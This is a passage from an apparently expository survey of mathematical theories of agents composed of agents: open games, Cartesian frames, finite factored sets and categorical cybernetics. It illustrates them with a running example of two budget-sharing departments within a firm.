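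Ghani and colleagues observe that an aggregate of two maximising agents need not maximise, and they give this as a reason for wanting a more general notion than maximisation. Bolt and colleagues define an agent as a game whose acceptable strategies in a given context don't depend on the starting strategy. F doesn't meet this definition in the variant, because the best response to SS is SS and the best response to HH is HH. So composing agents gives a game that may not be an agent.

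Permanently attaching a payoff table to a game can even hide that it has two players. Ghani and colleagues compare a prisoner's dilemma, with its payoffs attached, to a game in which one player picks a number from 1 to 4 and wants the highest. Each game has four strategies, one of which is always the best response, so the two games are equal under their definition. They call this a technical consequence of the definition and note that the games are distinct in a richer structure, a bicategory. The games are still isomorphic there, because the matching of strategies that made them equal still exists.

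If the table is fixed, we can always find an aim that fits its outcome, as with Dennett's lectern. We can see the two departments only when the table can vary, which it can while the wires are still open.

Open games therefore answer the first of our four questions but not the second. The firm is an open game, and the theory assigns it no aims of its own. When SS would be better for everyone, the theory correctly predicts HH, and to describe a firm that minds, we have to add another decision-maker whose payoff is the total. (Later work in categorical cybernetics gives players wires of their own, which makes it easier to say who controls what.)

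### Repeated games and empty threats

Adding a head office with its own decision exposes a weakness in the equilibrium condition. Suppose head office wants the highest total payoff after fines, and it first announces whether it will fine hoarders 3. Each department hears the announcement and then shares or hoards. In one equilibrium, head office imposes the fine, the departments plan to share if there is a fine and hoard otherwise, and the total payoff is 6.

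In another equilibrium, the departments plan to hoard whatever head office announces, and head office imposes no fine. The total is only 2, but head office expects −4 if it introduces the fine, because both departments would hoard and pay. Hoarding when fined would hurt the departments, but sequential composition tests their plan only against the announcement head office actually makes. As Bolt and colleagues point out, the theory gives Nash equilibria here and not subgame perfect ones.

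In *A Compositional Treatment of Iterated Open Games* (2017), Ghani, Kupke and colleagues added an operator that closes this gap. For a set A of earlier moves and a game H, they define a game A → H whose strategies contain a separate plan for each move in A. A strategy is an equilibrium only if each plan is an equilibrium of H after its move. With A = {fine, no fine}, the departments must share after a fine and hoard without one, so head office imposes the fine and the bad equilibrium disappears.

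The same operator allows endless repetition. An infinitely repeated game consists of one round followed by the infinitely repeated game, in which players can react to what happened in that round. If G is a single round with moves in Y, its infinite version G_ω must satisfy

G_ω ≅ (Y → G_ω) ∘ G.

The paper proves that a particular solution, called a final coalgebra, exists and has the expected properties. A strategy in G_ω maps each list of past moves to a strategy for the next round. The proof covers only games that observe nothing at the start and pass utility back unchanged. The first restriction just simplifies the presentation. The second fixes the coutility function by assumption, because the equation relating the coutility of the endless game to that of a single round doesn't always have a unique solution.

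The modeller chooses how to value an infinite sequence of rounds. Suppose each department in the budget game values a payoff next year at δ times the same payoff this year, with δ between 0 and 1. Each plans to share until someone hoards, and then to hoard every year after that. Sharing forever is worth 3/(1 − δ). Hoarding now brings 5 this year and 1 in every later year, which is worth 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Sharing is at least as good if δ is ½ or more. A composition rule therefore yields the cooperative equilibrium that seemed to show that games can't be composed, though it doesn't derive it from the one-round equilibrium.

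### Chance and private information

In the original theory, nothing happens by chance and everyone knows all the payoffs. Bolt and colleagues removed both restrictions, which they report was harder than they had expected. Letting both maps of a lens return probabilities, the obvious approach, makes sequential composition non-associative. A lens copies its input so that it can use it once to make a move and again to process the feedback, and the proofs assume that running a step and copying its result is the same as running the step twice. This assumption fails for a coin toss, because two tosses, unlike two copies of one toss, may differ.

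Their solution is a lens whose forward map produces both a move and a hidden record of what happened. The backward map uses that record instead of running the step again. Contexts also gain a set of hidden states, such as the strength of demand, which affect payoffs and may be correlated with what a player observes. A player in a Bayesian open game uses Bayes' rule to update its beliefs after an observation, then maximises expected utility. Bolt and colleagues show that this reproduces Harsanyi's standard theory of games with private information. In one of their examples, a job applicant who is talented with probability 1/10 decides whether to go to university, and an employer sets the wage without knowing the applicant's talent.

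The definition requires all players to begin with the same, correct probabilities. As it stands, it therefore does not cover the two departments that were each 90 per cent sure of opposite things about demand.

In *Compositional Game Theory, Compositionally*, Atkey, Kupke and colleagues (2021) complain that even the simplest open game is a list of eight items, and that every change to the definition, such as the Bayesian version or an earlier one with mixed (randomised) strategies, meant proving the category theorem again from scratch. They instead built the definition in stages, first the lenses, then the equilibrium condition, then the strategies, so that a change at one stage needs only a local check.

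Ghani's 2025 paper also covers approximate equilibria. He calls a strategy approximately optimal, with tolerance ε, if it is exactly optimal for some payoffs within ε of the true ones. In the budget game, a department facing a sharer gets 3 by sharing and 5 by not sharing. Changing each payoff by 1 can make both equal 4, so SS is an equilibrium with tolerance 1. For simultaneous games with finitely many choices, Ghani proves that approximating the whole game gives the same result as approximating its parts and then combining them. For sequential games he could prove only one direction of this equivalence. Such results are useful when replacing parts of a game, because a new department will rarely behave exactly like the old one.

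### Software and the design of institutions

Ghani and colleagues developed their definitions alongside a prototype in the programming language Haskell, because working out a nontrivial open game by hand is slow and error-prone. A later version accompanies *Composing games into complex institutions* (Frey, Hedges and colleagues, 2021), which presents the framework to social scientists. The user specifies a game and a strategy for every player, and the program lists the players who would gain by deviating and their better moves. An empty list means the strategies form an equilibrium. The program checks the strategies the user proposes, and in the published session the user searches for the equilibria.

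That session concerns irrigation in Nepal, where upstream farmers can leave too little water for those downstream. Three farmers in turn draw on a reservoir of 10 units, and each can open the gate a crack or flood the field. If all three open it a crack, each gets 2, and the program's output shows that any one of them could get 5 by flooding instead. There is an equilibrium in which all three flood, and another in which the first two flood and the third opens the gate a crack, presumably because no water is left for the third either way.

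Frey and colleagues add a monitor, who chooses whether to work or shirk and earns more when there is more to collect from the farmers. With a pay rate of 0.2 and a punishment rate of 0.7, it is an equilibrium for the monitor to work and all three farmers to take only their share. If the third farmer floods, the payoff falls from 1.6 to 0.5. If all the farmers flood and the monitor shirks, the monitor would gain by working, so this is not an equilibrium. The monitor is in effect a head office with its own incentives, which the program checks in the same way as the farmers'.

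After trying many such variants, Frey and colleagues concluded that no single mechanism would make fair sharing the only equilibrium, and that doing so requires combining several kinds of incentive. This is a modest finding about how parts produce the behaviour of a whole, and it holds for only one season, while real farmers meet again every year.

The paper models the structure of its other two cases but doesn't try to solve them. One is a market in carbon permits, with an initial allocation, a round of production, a resale market and a second round of production. The two production rounds can reuse the same module, and the wiring shows how the initial allocation can affect resale two stages later. In the other case, which follows the economist Leonid Hurwicz, a decision-maker chooses between a fixed wage and a piece rate, and a landlord and a worker then play the chosen game.

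Frey and colleagues call compositional game theory "a representational advance". Its advantage is that it makes models easier to change. For three farmers, the ordinary payoff table has 8 outcomes. Adding the monitor doubles that to 16, and changing the cost of monitoring then means editing 8 of them. In an open game, the modeller adds the monitor's boxes and wires, and the cost appears in one place. The approach offers no new equilibria and no faster way to find the existing ones, and Frey and colleagues say it overcomes no formal limitation of classical game theory.

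Zhu (2026), who is outside the group and proposes a rival framework in *Game Petri Nets*, gives a similar assessment. Zhu describes the composition of open games as algebraic and exact, but finds no built-in notion of shared resources, of processes that must wait for one another, or of which states a system can reach. The irrigation model doesn't need these because the farmers take turns, so the water level is just a number passed along a wire from one to the next. If two farmers could draw on the reservoir at once, the modeller would have to add a rule for dividing the water.

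## Cartesian frames: composing and splitting sets of actions, 2020–2021

In an open game, the wires fix which choices belong to the players inside and which belong to everyone else. Scott Garrabrant, a mathematician at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety non-profit, wanted a theory in which anyone describing a situation could change that division. He published the theory as a series of twelve posts in October and November 2020.

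In *Introduction to Cartesian Frames* (2020), the first of them, he objected to models that take "agent" and "environment" as basic, with a fixed channel of inputs and outputs between them. His example was AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal agent. Much like Descartes's soul, AIXI exchanges signals with the world but is not part of it, whereas real agents are part of the world they act on.

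Garrabrant started instead from a set of possible worlds, described from no particular point of view. He used the word "frame" for a way of dividing this set into an agent's side and an environment's side. The division is a choice of description, and the same worlds allow many frames. For the firm, we might put only the first department's choice on the agent's side, or both departments' choices. Garrabrant thought game theory had no good way to describe agents that overlap like this.

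### Tables of options

*Cartesian Frames* (Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild, 2021) defines a Cartesian frame over a set W of worlds as a triple C = (A, E, ·). A is the set of acts open to the agent, E is the set of states the environment might be in, and the function · gives the world *a* · *e* that results when the agent takes act *a* and the environment is in state *e*. We can write a small frame as a table with a row for each act and a column for each environment state.

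In the budget game, W contains the four outcomes SS, SH, HS and HH. The first department's frame, C₁, has two acts and two environments:

| | Second department shares | Second department hoards |
|---|---|---|
| **First department shares** | SS | SH |
| **First department hoards** | HS | HH |

The second department's frame, C₂, is the same table with rows and columns swapped. The firm's frame, D, puts both choices on the agent's side. It has four acts (SS, SH, HS and HH) and a single environment, so its table is one column.

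The cells contain worlds, whereas those of the table in the first section contained payoffs. Replacing each world with its pair of payoffs would turn C₁ back into that table. Garrabrant deliberately left payoffs out because he wanted a theory of what an agent could do, to which others might later add what it wants and what it actually does.

Mathematicians already knew these objects as Chu spaces, and Garrabrant renamed them only to mark his interpretation. Chu spaces come with a category in which the frames are the objects. (In the theory of open games, by contrast, the players are morphisms.) A morphism from C = (A, E, ·) to D = (B, F, ⋆) is a pair of functions, *g* : A → B and *h* : F → E, such that

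*a* · *h*(*f*) = *g*(*a*) ⋆ *f* for every *a* in A and *f* in F.

So *g* translates acts of C into acts of D, and *h* translates environments of D into environments of C. The equation, called the adjointness condition, requires the same world to result whether we translate the act into D or the environment into C.

One morphism from C₁ to the firm's frame D fits the first department's choice into the firm's, with the second department's choice fixed at sharing. Its *g* sends "share" to SS and "hoard" to HS, and its *h* sends the firm's only environment to "second department shares". Both sides of the equation give SS if the first department shares and HS if it hoards. The only other morphism from C₁ to D does the same with the second department hoarding.

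In this theory, two acts count as the same if they lead to the same world in every environment. Deleting a frame's duplicate rows and columns gives what Garrabrant and colleagues call its biextensional collapse. Two frames are biextensionally equivalent, written ≃, if their collapses differ only in their labels, and most of the theory treats equivalent frames as the same.

Whether two acts are duplicates depends on how much detail the worlds in W include. If they include only the firm's total payoff, the entries in the firm's column are 6, 5, 5 and 2, so SH and HS are duplicates and the firm has three acts instead of four. Any function from a detailed set of worlds to a coarser one converts all the frames over the first set into frames over the second and preserves the morphisms between them. Garrabrant and colleagues regard this ability to change the level of description and the definition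 of a subagent as the theory's two main contributions to the study of agency.

### When one agent is part of another

C is a subagent of D, written C ◁ D, if for every environment *e* of C there are a morphism (*g*, *h*) from C to D and an environment *f* of D such that *h*(*f*) = *e*. In other words, every situation the smaller agent might face must arise from some way of fitting it into the larger one. This is called the covering definition because the morphisms together cover all of C's environments. The first department, C₁, satisfies it because C₁ has two environments and each of the two morphisms above covers one.

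A second version, the currying definition, is closer to the ordinary idea of being part of a team. It uses a frame Z = (A, Y, ⋄) whose "worlds" are the acts of D. In the example, A contains the first department's choices and Y contains the second department's, and together these choices determine which of its four acts the firm performs. Using that act in D gives a new frame, D°(Z), in which act *a* in environment (*y*, *f*) leads to the world (*a* ⋄ *y*) ⋆ *f*. Under this definition, C ◁ D if C ≃ D°(Z) for some Z.

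In *Subagents of Cartesian Frames* (2020), Garrabrant explained this with a football player. Z is a close-up of the player and the rest of the team, who together determine what the team does. D°(Z) is the wider view, in which the player's environment includes both the teammates and the team's surroundings, such as rivals and referees. On this account, a subagent plays a game that determines what the larger agent will do.

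The two definitions are equivalent. Suppose C satisfies the covering definition. Let Y be the set of all morphisms (*g*, *h*) from C to D, and let *a* ⋄ (*g*, *h*) be *g*(*a*). By the adjointness condition, the column of D°(Z) for (*g*, *h*) and *f* equals C's column for *h*(*f*). Covering means that every column of C has this form, so D°(Z) and C have the same columns, apart from repeats. Conversely, holding *y* fixed in any Z gives a morphism into D, and these morphisms cover every environment.

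C₁'s passing the test is less significant than it looks. The firm in our example can bring about any of the four worlds, and Garrabrant proved that every frame over W is a subagent of such an agent, even the frame of a bystander who has one act and no influence on anything.

The definition excludes more when something outside the firm can vary. Suppose each world also records whether demand is high or low. The firm now has four acts and two environments, and the first department, with two acts and four environments, is still its subagent. But consider a frame in which the market chooses demand and the departments' choices are its environment. For a morphism from the market to the firm, the left side of the adjointness equation would contain the demand that the market chose, and the right side would contain the demand in the firm's environment. These would have to agree even when one is high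 and the other low, so no such morphism exists and the market is not a subagent of the firm. (The bystander still is.)

Every agent is a subagent of itself, and a subagent of a subagent is a subagent. But two different agents can also be subagents of each other, so we can't read C ◁ D as "C is smaller than D". In Garrabrant's example, Alice and Bob will have either cake or pie. Alice can choose cake, choose pie or leave the choice to Bob, and she is a subagent of the pair. If she commits to deciding for herself, she can only choose between cake and pie, which is all the pair can do. The pair is therefore equivalent to a version of Alice with fewer options, which makes it a subagent of Alice.

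### Teammates and commitments

The Alice example works because Garrabrant used "subagent" for two relations that most people would keep apart. In his usage, a player is a subagent of a team, and an agent that has made a commitment is a subagent of the same agent before it made the commitment. He argued that these are best seen as special cases of one concept, partly because his definition is simple.

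An additive subagent has the same environment as the larger agent but fewer acts. If the first department commits to sharing, C₁ loses its second row, leaving only SS and SH. The relation is written ◁₊ because adding acts would restore the original agent.

For a multiplicative subagent, written C ◁× D, there must be sets X, Y and Z and a function *p* from X × Y × Z to W such that

C ≃ (X, Y × Z) and D ≃ (X × Y, Z),

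with *p* giving the resulting world in both frames. The larger agent chooses from both X and Y, while the smaller one chooses from X and finds Y in its environment. To check this for the first department, let X be its choices, Y the second department's choices, and Z the firm's single environment. Then (X, Y × Z) is C₁ and (X × Y, Z) is D, so C₁ ◁× D. Swapping X and Y shows the same for C₂.

*Additive and Multiplicative Subagents* (2020) describes additive subagents as having fewer options and multiplicative subagents as having "less refined" ones. The first department acting alone can only narrow the outcome to a pair of worlds, whereas the firm can pick a single world.

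The main theorem about subagents shows that these two kinds are enough. C ◁ D if and only if there is an agent M such that

C ◁× M ◁₊ D.

So we can get from any subagent to the larger agent by first adding teammates and then adding options. To prove this, suppose C ◁ D, and take the frame Z from the currying definition. Its cells contain acts of D, but perhaps not all of them. Let M be D without the acts missing from Z. M has D's environment and a subset of its acts, so it is an additive subagent of D. Every act of M appears somewhere in Z, and Garrabrant and colleagues prove that this makes C a multiplicative subagent of M. The converse holds because additive and multiplicative subagents are both subagents, and the subagent relation is transitive.

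The committed department illustrates the theorem. It faces two environments and has only one act, sharing, but it is still a subagent of the firm. Only the firm's acts SS and SH are compatible with the department's commitment, so M is the firm with HS and HH ruled out. M is an additive subagent of the original firm, and the committed department is one member of M.

Garrabrant's example is a group of children who may play baseball or football. Alice the football player is a member of the football team, which is the group once it has committed to football. The theorem guarantees that an intermediate agent M exists, but Garrabrant conceded that M may look less natural in other cases.

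### Moving the boundary

Garrabrant and colleagues define four operations for changing a frame. Committing deletes acts, and assuming deletes environments. If the first department assumes that the second will share, C₁ keeps only its first column, which contains SS and HS.

The theory splits an agent by externalising, which moves part of the agent's choice into the environment. We first sort the agent's acts into groups. For the firm, one group could be SS and HS, in which the second department shares, and the other SH and HH, in which it hoards. One new agent picks a group, and the other picks a rule that selects one act from each group. Each treats the other's choice as part of its environment.

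There are four such rules for the first department: always share, always hoard, copy the second department, or do the opposite. So in this split, the second department moves first and the first can respond. Neither of the resulting frames is C₁ or C₂, although C₁ and C₂ are also multiplicative subagents of the firm. The firm's frame therefore doesn't determine whether its two departments move at the same time or one after the other.

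This difference can change the outcome. In the variant of the budget game where hoarding against a sharer brings only 2, both SS and HH are equilibria when the departments choose simultaneously. If the second department chooses before the first, the first does best to copy its choice. The second therefore expects 3 from sharing and 1 from hoarding, so both share.

Internalising, the reverse of externalising, moves part of the environment into the agent. If we start with C₁ and internalise the second department's choice, we get exactly the firm, an agent with four acts and one environment.

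### Putting the departments together

Internalising starts with one department and absorbs the other, whereas the tensor product, ⊗, the theory's monoidal product, treats the two departments symmetrically. In *Multiplicative Operations on Cartesian Frames* (2020), Garrabrant compared it to an AI supervisor that controls two robots at once and can make them work as a team.

The acts of C₁ ⊗ C₂ are all the pairs of acts (*a*₁, *a*₂), one for each department. The environments are harder to define, because each department's environment contains the other department. An environment for the team is a pair of functions. One, *g*, gives the environment that the second department faces for each act of the first, and the other, *h*, does the reverse. Both departments must end up in the same world, so

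*a*₁ · *h*(*a*₂) = *a*₂ ⋆ *g*(*a*₁)

for every pair of acts, where · and ⋆ belong to C₁ and C₂. This is the adjointness condition again, for morphisms from C₁ to C₂ with its rows and columns swapped.

The budget game has four possible functions *g* and four possible functions *h*, which makes 16 pairs. On the left of the equation, the first department does *a*₁, so on the right, *g* must map *a*₁ to the second department's environment in which the first does *a*₁. Likewise, *h* must map each of the second department's acts to the first department's environment in which the second does that act. Only one of the 16 pairs meets both conditions, so the tensor product has four acts and one environment, and it is the firm's frame D.

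If the worlds also record demand, there are 256 pairs, two of which satisfy the equation, one for each level of demand. Garrabrant did a calculation of the same form for three people voting on whether to have a party, where the third voter corresponds to demand.

The tensor product can go wrong when the description of the worlds is coarser. Suppose the worlds record only whether the firm reaches a total payoff of 5, which it does unless both departments hoard. Each department's table then reads:

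| | Other department shares | Other department hoards |
|---|---|---|
| **Share** | reached | reached |
| **Hoard** | reached | missed |

The correct pair of functions still satisfies the equation, but so does a pair in which each department assumes that the other always shares. If both hoard, the first department takes the world to be HS and the second takes it to be SH. The detailed description ruled this pair out because HS and SH are different worlds, but both count as "reached" in the coarse description, so the contradiction disappears. The tensor product therefore gains an environment in which the firm reaches its target even when both departments hoard. The real firm can always choose to miss the target, but the firm built from the coarse frames can't guarantee that it will miss.

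Garrabrant found the same problem in the party example. If the worlds record only whether the party takes place, a voter's frame is the same under majority rule as under a scheme in which a coin toss may make one of the voters dictator. Two voters acting together have different powers under the two schemes, but we can't tell this from their separate frames. He responded with a variant called the sub-tensor, in which we can drop some environments as long as we can still recover each member's frame. In the budget example, we can recover both departments' frames with or without the spurious environment, so both versions of the firm meet this condition, and we need other information to know which one is real.

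This is a limitation for a theory of nested agents. Garrabrant wanted both to combine agents and to change the level of description, but combining the departments and then coarsening the worlds may give a different firm from coarsening first. People usually describe large organisations coarsely, so the difference would matter most for the cases of greatest interest.

The tensor product also requires agents that don't overlap. If one agent can guarantee something that the other can prevent, their tensor product has acts but no environments, and so no possible worlds. For example, the first department can guarantee that it shares, but the firm can prevent this by choosing HH, because the firm's choice includes the department's. The theory can therefore describe a department and its firm as overlapping agents, but not as two parties to a dispute. Kulveit wants a formalism that can describe such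 conflicts between levels.

Like parallel composition in open games, the tensor product doesn't record which departments belong to which firm. Two departments from different firms form a superagent just as easily as two that share a budget and a head office.

### Control and observation

Garrabrant also replaced inputs and outputs with definitions that depend only on the table. An agent can ensure a set of worlds if some row lies entirely inside the set, and can prevent it if some row lies entirely outside. It controls the set if it can do both. The first department controls whether it shares, but not whether both departments share, because it can prevent SS but not ensure it. The firm controls whether both share, and so does the first department once it has assumed that the second will share.

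Observation is the ability to make one's act depend on a fact. An agent can observe whether the world is in a given set if, for any two of its acts, it has an act that gives the same result as the first when the world is in the set and as the second when it isn't. In C₁, the first department can't observe the second's choice, because it has no act that amounts to "share if the other shares, otherwise hoard". The department that chooses among four rules can observe the other's choice.

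An agent whose environment isn't empty therefore can't observe what it controls. If a department could both control and observe whether it shares, it would have an act equivalent to "hoard if I share, and share if I hoard", and no world could result from that act.

A superagent therefore can't observe some things that its parts can. If one department of a firm moves after another, it can observe the other's choice, but the firm that contains both controls that choice and so can't observe it. This makes sense for a perfectly unified agent, but a real firm's head office spends much of its time trying to find out what its departments are doing. To describe that, we would have to give head office its own frame, with the departments in its environment.

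### Missing beliefs and goals

Cartesian frames represent agents at every level with the same type of object. The departments, the firm and the holding company are all frames, and the tensor product of two frames is another frame. Cartesian frames also define which agents are parts of which others, which open games do not.

But the frames can't predict whether the firm will reach SS. The original budget game, the variant, and the version with a fine of 3 for hoarding differ only in payoffs, so all three have the same frames over the four outcomes, even though they lead to different behaviour. Writing the payoffs into the worlds would distinguish the games but still wouldn't predict behaviour, because the theory has no rule for choosing among the rows.

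The firm's frame also assumes that its members cooperate, though getting them to do so is the most difficult part of the problem. SS is one of the firm's four acts, so a firm that wants the highest total can choose it. The tensor product gives a team every combination of acts its members could perform together, whether or not they have any reason to cooperate. Von Neumann and Morgenstern made the same assumption when they counted everything a coalition could achieve by acting together.

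Garrabrant and colleagues saw this freedom as an advantage. Arrow's theorem concerns group preferences over a fixed list of alternatives, whereas a group of frames can have options that none of its members has. The researchers suggested holding groups and individuals to the same standard of rationality, for example by asking whether each maximises expected utility. They also asked whether a group's members share its values, and how well a group can act when some don't. Both are good questions about the budget game, but the researchers offered them as possible uses of the theory and didn't answer them.

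Kulveit called Cartesian frames a "nice stab" at a theory of hierarchical agency, but thought them better suited to representing actions than beliefs, goals or intentionality. This seems right, though the gap is wider for beliefs than for goals. Adding a utility function only requires a number for each world, and Garrabrant and colleagues expected it to be fairly straightforward. A frame also has a set of environments, which Garrabrant suggested reading as what the agent is uncertain about. An agent can rule environments out by assuming, but it can't treat one as more likely than another. The two departments that were each 90 per cent sure of opposite things about demand would have the same environments as two departments with no opinion.

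In 2021, Garrabrant and colleagues listed open problems for the theory, starting with its lack of probability. They noted that without a probability measure over environments, one can't express in the theory that an agent maximises expected utility. They also wanted to know what structure the subagents of a given frame form, and whether one can generate a set of subagents that stays complete under the theory's operations. The remaining, more technical items included rebuilding the theory purely from category theory and exploring its links to linear logic, a branch of logic whose connectives correspond to ways of combining frames.

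### Finite factored sets

Garrabrant didn't add probabilities or utilities later. In 2021 he introduced finite factored sets, a theory of time and causation that he hoped would replace much of his work on Cartesian frames.

Garrabrant explained the idea to Filan in *Finite Factored Sets with Scott Garrabrant*. A partition divides a set into parts that don't overlap, so it can be treated as a question with one answer for each part. A factorisation is a set of these questions where every combination of answers picks out exactly one element. For the budget game's four outcomes, "Did the first department share?" and "Did the second department share?" form a factorisation. So do "Did the first department share?" and "Did both do the same?" If the first department shared and both did the same, the outcome is SS. If the first shared and the second did not, the outcome is SH. The other two combinations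 also pick out one outcome each.

The theory grew out of Garrabrant's dissatisfaction with causal diagrams, in which arrows connect variables to their effects. An agent acts on a forecast, which is a rough version of what will happen, and the act then affects what happens. Drawing this with arrows easily produces a loop, which causal diagrams don't allow. Garrabrant hoped to avoid the loop by separating a detailed fact from its rough version and letting the rough version come first. He needed a theory that could handle variables that summarize other variables, which he thought causal diagrams handled badly.

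Subagents get a new definition. Let C be the choices of a possible subagent, D the choices of a possible superagent, and W the facts about the world that we care about. C is a subagent of D if D screens off C from W, which means that once we know D, learning C adds nothing to what we know about W. Garrabrant's example is a team that debates in private and deals with the outside world only through official channels. Once we know what came through those channels, we can't learn anything more about the team's effects on the world from its private debate.

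For example, suppose we know only how many departments shared. If W is the firm's total payoff, this number determines it, so learning what the first department did adds nothing, and the department counts as a subagent of whatever produces the number. If W also includes each department's payoff, the number is not enough, because when exactly one department shared, we need to know which one to tell who received 5 and who received 0. Whether the first department is a subagent therefore depends on what we include in W.

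The new definition is simpler than the old one, but Garrabrant suspected that the translation had lost something. C and W are interchangeable in it, so a subagent could trade places with the world, whereas the definition for Cartesian frames has no such symmetry. The new definition also applies to any partitions, including ones that nobody would call agents. Filan asked whether some restriction on what counts as an agent might fix this. Garrabrant replied that he was partly trying to avoid making that choice, and that he felt more confused about how to define an agent than he had before factored sets. The new theory's account of agents made of agents was therefore less developed at that point than that of Cartesian frames, which it was meant to absorb.

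Cartesian frames have had more influence as a way of thinking than as a tool for calculation. Ben Pace, who reviewed *Introduction to Cartesian Frames* for the forum LessWrong, rated it highly because it changed how he saw his own life, by making him ask which facts about the world he could force to be true. He said he hadn't grasped the idea the first few times he read the mathematics. Later posts that linked to the introduction include a 2022 series on the boundaries of agents, a 2023 model of agency that doesn't separate agent from environment, and a 2025 overview of work on AI safety. Their subjects suggest that people took up Garrabrant's question about where an agent ends more readily than his calculus of subagents.

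## Categorical cybernetics: agents as controllable components, 2021–2026

The open-games researchers also had difficulty saying where the agent is. In an open game, only the equilibrium condition shows that someone inside the game is choosing. Capucci, Gavranović and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Foundations of Categorical Cybernetics*, objected that this conflates agents with decisions. The group, at the University of Strathclyde, included Jules Hedges, who had helped create open games.

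The parallel rule tests one decision at a time, which causes a problem when one agent makes two decisions. In the variant of the budget game where hoarding against a sharer brings only 2, the total is 6 at SS and 2 everywhere else. Suppose head office makes both choices and wants the highest total. If we draw this as two decisions side by side, each with the total as its payoff, HH counts as an equilibrium because changing either decision alone leaves the total at 2. But head office could change both and get 6. The rule misses this because it treats head office as two players who can't coordinate.

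Merging the two decisions into one box with four moves would help here, but is awkward when the decisions come at different points in the game. Capucci and colleagues instead gave the players their own wires. They called the result categorical cybernetics, after the older study of control and feedback.

### The third side of the box

The construction starts from lenses, which already appeared inside open games. Written out, a lens from (X, S) to (Y, R) is a pair of functions,

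*f* : X → Y and *f*′ : X × R → S.

The backward map *f*′ uses both the original input and the feedback on the output to work out what to return to the left. To chain this lens with a second one, (*g*, *g*′) from (Y, R) to (Z, Q), we run the forward maps in order and the backward maps in reverse:

*x* ↦ *g*(*f*(*x*)) and (*x*, *q*) ↦ *f*′(*x*, *g*′(*f*(*x*), *q*)).

Head office's fine is one example. A payoff table is also a lens, with no output on its right. It takes the choices and immediately returns the payoffs.

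A parametrised lens has another pair of wires on a third side, usually drawn at the top. If these carry the sets P and Q, the two maps become

*f* : P × X → Y and *f*′ : P × X × R → Q × S.

P carries a controller's signal into the process, and Q carries feedback up to the controller. Chaining two parametrised lenses keeps both pairs of control wires, so each part of the process can still have its own controller. Capucci and colleagues call the horizontal part the arena, and the agents act on it from above. (They work with optics, a generalisation of lenses that includes the hidden record from Bayesian open games.)

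For a department in the budget game, P is {S, H} and Q is the set of real numbers. The forward map sends the controller's signal out as the department's move, and the backward map sends the payoff up. Nothing in this lens prefers a high payoff to a low one. The preference belongs to the controller, in the form of a selection function such as argmax, which is now outside the box. (Capucci and colleagues call it a selection relation.)

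Capucci and colleagues prove that a parametrised lens together with a selection relation determines an ordinary open game, and that this translation preserves both kinds of composition. We can't in general translate back, because an open game doesn't specify its players' rewards separately.

### One controller or two

We can now attach different controllers to the same two departments. When each department has its own controller, Capucci and colleagues combine the two selection relations with the Nash product, written ⊠. This product applies the same test as the parallel composition of open games, so in a prisoner's dilemma it again gives mutual defection.

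We can put both departments under one controller by placing another lens between the controller and the departments' control wires. Its forward map passes on a pair of choices, and its backward map adds the two payoffs. The controller compares these totals, so in a prisoner's dilemma it picks mutual cooperation. We can read the extra lens as part of the game, which now has one ordinary maximiser, or as part of the player, who now maximises the sum of the payoffs. Capucci and colleagues show that the two readings are equivalent.

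The backward map can also count the first department's payoff double, which makes the result a weighted sum of the kind in Harsanyi's theorem. The forward map can copy a single signal to both departments, so that the controller can only tell both to share or both to hoard.

| Controllers | Accepted in the budget game | Accepted in the variant |
|---|---|---|
| Two, each receiving its own department's payoff | HH | SS and HH |
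| One, receiving the total | SS | SS |
| One, counting the first department double | HS | SS |
| One, sending the same signal to both and receiving the total | SS | SS |

The last and second rows differ in other games. If hoarding against a sharer brought 7 instead of 5, a controller with two separate signals would choose HS or SH, for a total of 7. A controller limited to one signal would stay at SS, for a total of 6.

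The framework makes progress on what kind of thing the firm is, because a department's controller and the firm's controller are both selection relations and we can treat either as a player in a larger game. We can also describe a firm that aims for the highest total without adding a third department to represent that aim.

But the framework does not derive that firm from its departments. Its selection relations form a category. With options and payoffs fixed, there is a morphism from one controller to another only when the second accepts everything the first accepts in every game. The budget game rules out a morphism in either direction, because the pair of separate controllers accepts only HH and the controller that receives the total accepts only SS. So the theory contains both a firm that consists of its departments and a firm with a sensible aim, but a modeller has to choose between them.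 Letting the departments keep their controllers and giving head office a third one, which sets the fine, only adds another player.

Capucci and colleagues remark that agency is a property of the model of a system, not of the system itself. In their mathematics, a control wire is an ordinary input drawn at a different angle, so a modeller can let an agent act through any input. Dennett's intentional stance is also the observer's choice, but it has to yield predictions, and redrawing a wire does not.

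### Learners

The same structure can describe machine learning. Suppose a learner predicts a firm's sales as *p* times *x*, where *x* is the advertising budget and *p* is an adjustable parameter. This is a parametrised lens with *p* on the control wire. If *p* = 2 and *x* = 3, the prediction is 6. If the true figure is 7, the feedback on the prediction is 6 − 7 = −1. The backward map multiplies this by *x* to get −3, the feedback on the parameter, and by *p* to get −2, the feedback for whatever supplied the input.

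Gradient descent is also a lens, attached to the control wires. Its backward map replaces *p* with *p* − α∇*p*, where ∇*p* is the feedback on the parameter and α sets the step size. With α = 0.1, *p* becomes 2.3, and the prediction improves to 6.9. If another learner supplied *x*, it would use the −2 in the same way. Chaining lenses therefore reproduces backpropagation, the standard way to train neural networks. The survey *Category-Theoretical and Topos-Theoretical Frameworks in Machine Learning* (2024) describes this programme as reducing every component of gradient-based learning to a parametrised lens.

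Capucci and colleagues also describe a generative adversarial network, in which one neural network, the generator, produces fake images and another, the discriminator, assigns each image a cost that should be low for real images and high for fakes. Both networks receive feedback from the cost of the fakes. The generator adjusts its parameters to lower that cost and the discriminator adjusts its own to raise it, so the diagram represents their conflict as a difference of sign on the control wires. The discriminator appears twice in the diagram, once for fake images and once for real ones. A copying lens sends the same parameters to both places and adds up the feedback, as the head office did when it sent a single signal to the two departments.

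The third side of a game still holds a relation that marks some choices as acceptable, whereas that of a learner holds a procedure that updates its parameters. Capucci and colleagues say that parametrised optics by themselves lack the feedback mechanism that closes the loop. The common shape shows which signals reach an agent, but the modeller must still specify what the agent does with them.

### Value iteration and reinforcement learning

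In reinforcement learning, an agent learns from rewards as it acts. Hedges and Rodríguez Sakamoto (2022), in *Value Iteration is Optic Composition*, began with its classical foundation, dynamic programming, in which the agent already has a full model of its environment. In each state *x*, a policy π picks an action, which brings a reward U and leads to a next state. A value function V estimates the total reward to come from each state, and a discount factor β, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The following step, called value improvement, gives a better estimate of how good the policy is:

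V′(*x*) = U(*x*, π(*x*)) + βV(next state).

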